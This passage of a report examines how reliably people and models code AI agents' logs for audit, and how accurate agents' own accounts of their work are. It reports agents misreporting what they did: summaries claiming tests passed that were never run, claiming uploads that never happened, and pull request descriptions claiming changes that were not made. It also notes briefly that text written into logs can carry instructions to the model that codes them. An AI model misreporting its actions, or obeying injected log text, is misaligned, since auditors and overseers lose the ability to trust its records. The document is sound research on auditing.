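| Two people, 90 quotes from agent runs | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
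| A person and each of the three models, 36 quotes | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| The three models, 523 passages from 10 runs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Coders still agreed well on the ten broad actions when they moved from tidy sentences in papers to what agents had written, but their agreement on subactions fell from 0.72 to 0.44. Broad codes are easier to agree on, as the political event data also suggested.

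At the leaf level, the three models agreed with one another far more than the two people agreed with each other or any model agreed with a person. The models may apply the written definitions more consistently, or similar training may have given them similar habits. Either way, their agreement is weak evidence that the codes are right. It also covers only passages that all three models chose to code.

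The models agreed more on which actions were most common than on individual codes. On 25 runs from each of three agents, they ranked the ten actions by frequency in almost the same order. An auditor could therefore trust a rough profile of an agent's behaviour more than any single code.

### Why Act-ONOMY would not count refunds

Act-ONOMY is not designed for audit. Much of it describes what happens before an agent affects anything outside itself, such as reasoning and planning, so good agreement on those codes would not help a consumer authority. Paying for the cracked dishwasher could be coded as "executing", because the agent carries out a decision, or as "grounding", which includes sending commands to outside software. One of its lowest-level codes covers telling a user about a refusal, but the examples concern questions outside the agent's knowledge or role, and no code distinguishes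 refusing a refund from refusing to chat about the weather.

The vocabulary also comes from papers, which tend to describe what agents are designed to do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the vocabulary may therefore leave out low-level behaviour that appears only in the records. They advise readers to treat the raw records as the primary evidence.

Agreement was lower in a later and much larger application of Act-ONOMY. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, to label 947,383 steps from 27,803 agent runs. They compared its labels with one person's on 56 steps. The pooled kappa was 0.30 for the ten actions and 0.25 for "executing", the action closest to an outside effect.

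This test was harder because both coders also had to choose which parts of each step to label, and the model was weaker than the three that Gao and colleagues used. But some of the errors were systematic. The model marked planning in 22 steps, compared with 11 for the person, and marked no memory operations, although the person marked them in 13 steps.

### Other tests on agents' records

Coders agree more often when the question is narrow and the record contains the answer. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, three people judged whether an agent had passed or failed in 100 runs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.78. *Harness-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which two people chose the same set of error labels for 97 of 100 runs, and a model did about as well. Its coders had to support each label with at least two specific observations quoted from the record. The 97 per cent is raw agreement, so it would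 be less impressive if most runs had no errors.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also reports high raw agreement on 25 records: 92.6 per cent between experts and 95.7 per cent between the experts and a model. The experts seem to have reviewed labels the model had already written, which may have biased them towards its answers.

Agreement is lower when coders have to diagnose what went wrong. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software backgrounds practised on examples and then chose one main cause for each failed run from four categories. Their kappa was 0.62. A fourth person, who could overrule them, chose a different set of categories in 21 per cent of 536 runs. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looking for invented facts in long transcripts had a kappa of 0.40 because they differed on what counted as invented.

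The four categories in *Repair or Resample?* come from MAST, a widely used list of 14 ways teams of agents fail. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), MAST's creators reported a kappa of 0.77 for agreement between a model and experts. When *Ask Your Advisor* applied the list to different agents, a person and a model chose the same main label for 35 of 40 failed runs.

High agreement figures can also come from the way researchers settle disputes. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), a person and an automatic classifier judged 98 outputs, with a kappa of 0.71. The person then reviewed the 13 disputed outputs again, seeing only the relevant passage of each, and changed 10 answers, all towards the classifier's. Kappa rose to 0.94. Many of the original answers were probably mistakes, since the person had overlooked tool calls in long texts. But nobody rechecked the 85 outputs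 on which the two had agreed, so any errors they shared remain. For an audit, the kappa calculated before disputes are settled is more useful, because coders at different firms don't meet to settle their differences.

Any two firms that apply the same fixed rules to the same command will get the same code. *HarnessBridge* (2026), for instance, sorts coding agents' steps into ten categories by the form of the command, so "grep" always counts as a search. The code can still be wrong, as it often was when simple rules were used to identify destructive tools.

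### Fitting tools and logs to existing standards

A coder translating a log into an existing standard has to understand both. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, used a model to classify 177,436 public MCP tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act. People agreed with the model's classification 81 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.7.

Stein also mapped the tools to O*NET, the US government's classification of occupations, to estimate how consequential each tool is. O*NET scores each occupation from 0 to 100 for the impact of its decisions, and Stein treated scores above 75 as high stakes. For this mapping, agreement was 78 per cent but kappa was only 0.32. An occupation is also an indirect guide to what an action does, because the same email tool can send a lunch invitation or a dismissal letter.

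Piet, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs*, tested Matryoshka, a system that translates logs into OCSF, the security industry's common schema. It used a model to turn five kinds of raw computer log into named fields and then map those fields to OCSF. The researchers ran typical security searches on the result. Searches that used Matryoshka's own field names found 95 per cent of the right entries, and 96 per cent of the entries they returned were correct. With the standard OCSF names, these figures fell to 69 and 66 per cent.

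The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old, and a current one would probably do better. But part of the problem is ambiguity in the standard, which a better model can't resolve. OCSF has tens of thousands of fields, and some definitions overlap. For example, one field is for the source of a login event and another is for the machine that the login targeted. Piet and colleagues point out that, by the definitions alone, the machine where someone logs in could arguably go in either.

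### Keeping everything and coding it later

If agreeing on codes is this difficult, organisations could instead keep the full record of what each agent read, wrote and did, and have a model code it when an auditor asks. Zhao and colleagues took a similar approach, coding runs that other groups had already published.

There are two good arguments for having the auditor assign codes later, from the logged records. The first is that the codes can be revised. If a vocabulary gains a "voucher" code in 2028, the auditor can apply it to the records from 2027 and compare the two years, which is impossible if the old log contains only "other". The second is that the auditor can use the same coder for every firm, so one firm can't choose milder codes than another.

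The main argument against it is that even large collections of records have gaps, which no model can fill afterwards. Of the 345,667 records that Zhao and colleagues collected, 18,294 contained only a result and no steps. The records of another 698 runs, all from one source, covered only the final phase. Wang and colleagues treat permissions as something a logging system has to record separately, because an agent's identity and messages don't show what it was allowed to do. A "full" record of the dishwasher refund might therefore contain every word of the chat and still not show whether the manager's approval was valid.

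Volume is also a problem, although falling prices will probably ease it. One public collection of 5,851 coding sessions contains about 2.7 million turns. Zhao and colleagues had 179,747 suitable runs but, to limit the cost, coded at most 30 for each combination of model, task and agent software. Such sampling works well for estimating a refusal rate but could easily miss a rare event, such as a single deleted backup.

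Full records also worsen the privacy problem that audit logs already have, because a shop would have to keep customers' complaints, photographs and addresses in case they were needed to apply a future code. Agents' records contain such details even when nobody means to collect them. The public coding sessions, for example, include developers' prompts and the names of their projects.

When a model assigns the codes, its replacement may code quite differently. Gao and colleagues warn that results become harder to reproduce as companies retire their models. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* reports that three models with identical instructions had an average kappa of 0.12 when they labelled medical text. If a shop's refusal rate fell from 12 to 9 per cent in the month when the auditor changed models, the auditor would need both models to code the same month's records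 before attributing the fall to the shop.

People could also try to influence the coding. Piet and colleagues warn that anyone who can write text into a log can include instructions for the model that reads it. A customer, or an agent that has read a malicious web page, might do so. Matryoshka avoids this by using the model only once, to write fixed rules that then process new entries at over 200 lines a second.

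A mixture seems better than either extreme. The shop's software would record the code, amount, approval and outcome when the agent acts. The shop would also keep full records for a random sample of cases, with tighter limits on who can see them. An auditor could recode the sample to estimate how often the original codes were wrong, or to see what a new code would have changed.

### Agents' accounts of their own actions

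The records that a model will later code contain both the agent's tool calls and what the agent wrote about them. The agent's closing summary would be convenient to rely on because it is short and readable. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the tool calls in the 5,851 coding sessions.

On average, a summary referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions in its session. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims, so the summaries omitted actions mainly because they were short. An auditor therefore can't use a summary to establish that an agent did *not* do something. A model that saw only the summaries scored about 0.2 out of 1 at listing the types of action taken.

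Some claims in the summaries were also false. According to one summary, all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. According to another, the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log contains no upload. When an agent departed from its original plan, its summary tended to be closer to the plan than to what the agent had done.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common false claims are. Their checking model classed 35 per cent of claims as unsupported, but it agreed poorly with a person (kappa 0.19) on 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle. The model classed 66 of them as supported by the log, and the person only 36. This bias towards accepting the agent's claims is worrying in a coder for audits. The researchers published the failed check and drew no conclusions from the 35 per cent.

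Serious mismatches are rarer in pull requests, which are code changes that an agent proposes with a description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests and found that 1.7 per cent had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. This figure is rough because their scoring method missed 45 per cent of the mismatches in a sample that people had checked. Of 432 descriptions that people judged at least partly wrong, 45 per cent claimed changes that the agent had not made, which was the most common fault, and 22 per cent left out significant changes.

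The rate varied about twentyfold between agents, from 0.4 per cent for Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot. If two firms took their action codes from these descriptions, a gap that large could make a comparison between them misleading, as uneven error rates did in the deletion example.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analyses users' reports of agent failures and classes 679 of them (10.3 per cent) as cases where the agent misreported its own actions. People mostly post when something has gone wrong, so this is a share of complaints, not of all agent runs.

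An agent can misreport an action even if it has no tendency to mislead. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, describe how the software between a model and its tools can cause such errors. When a model requests a change to one line, the software may change every matching line without reporting this to the model. The software may also shorten a long test report and cut out the failure. Such errors are another reason to take the outcome code from the system that carried out the action, such as the payment service, and to keep the agent's account in a separate field.
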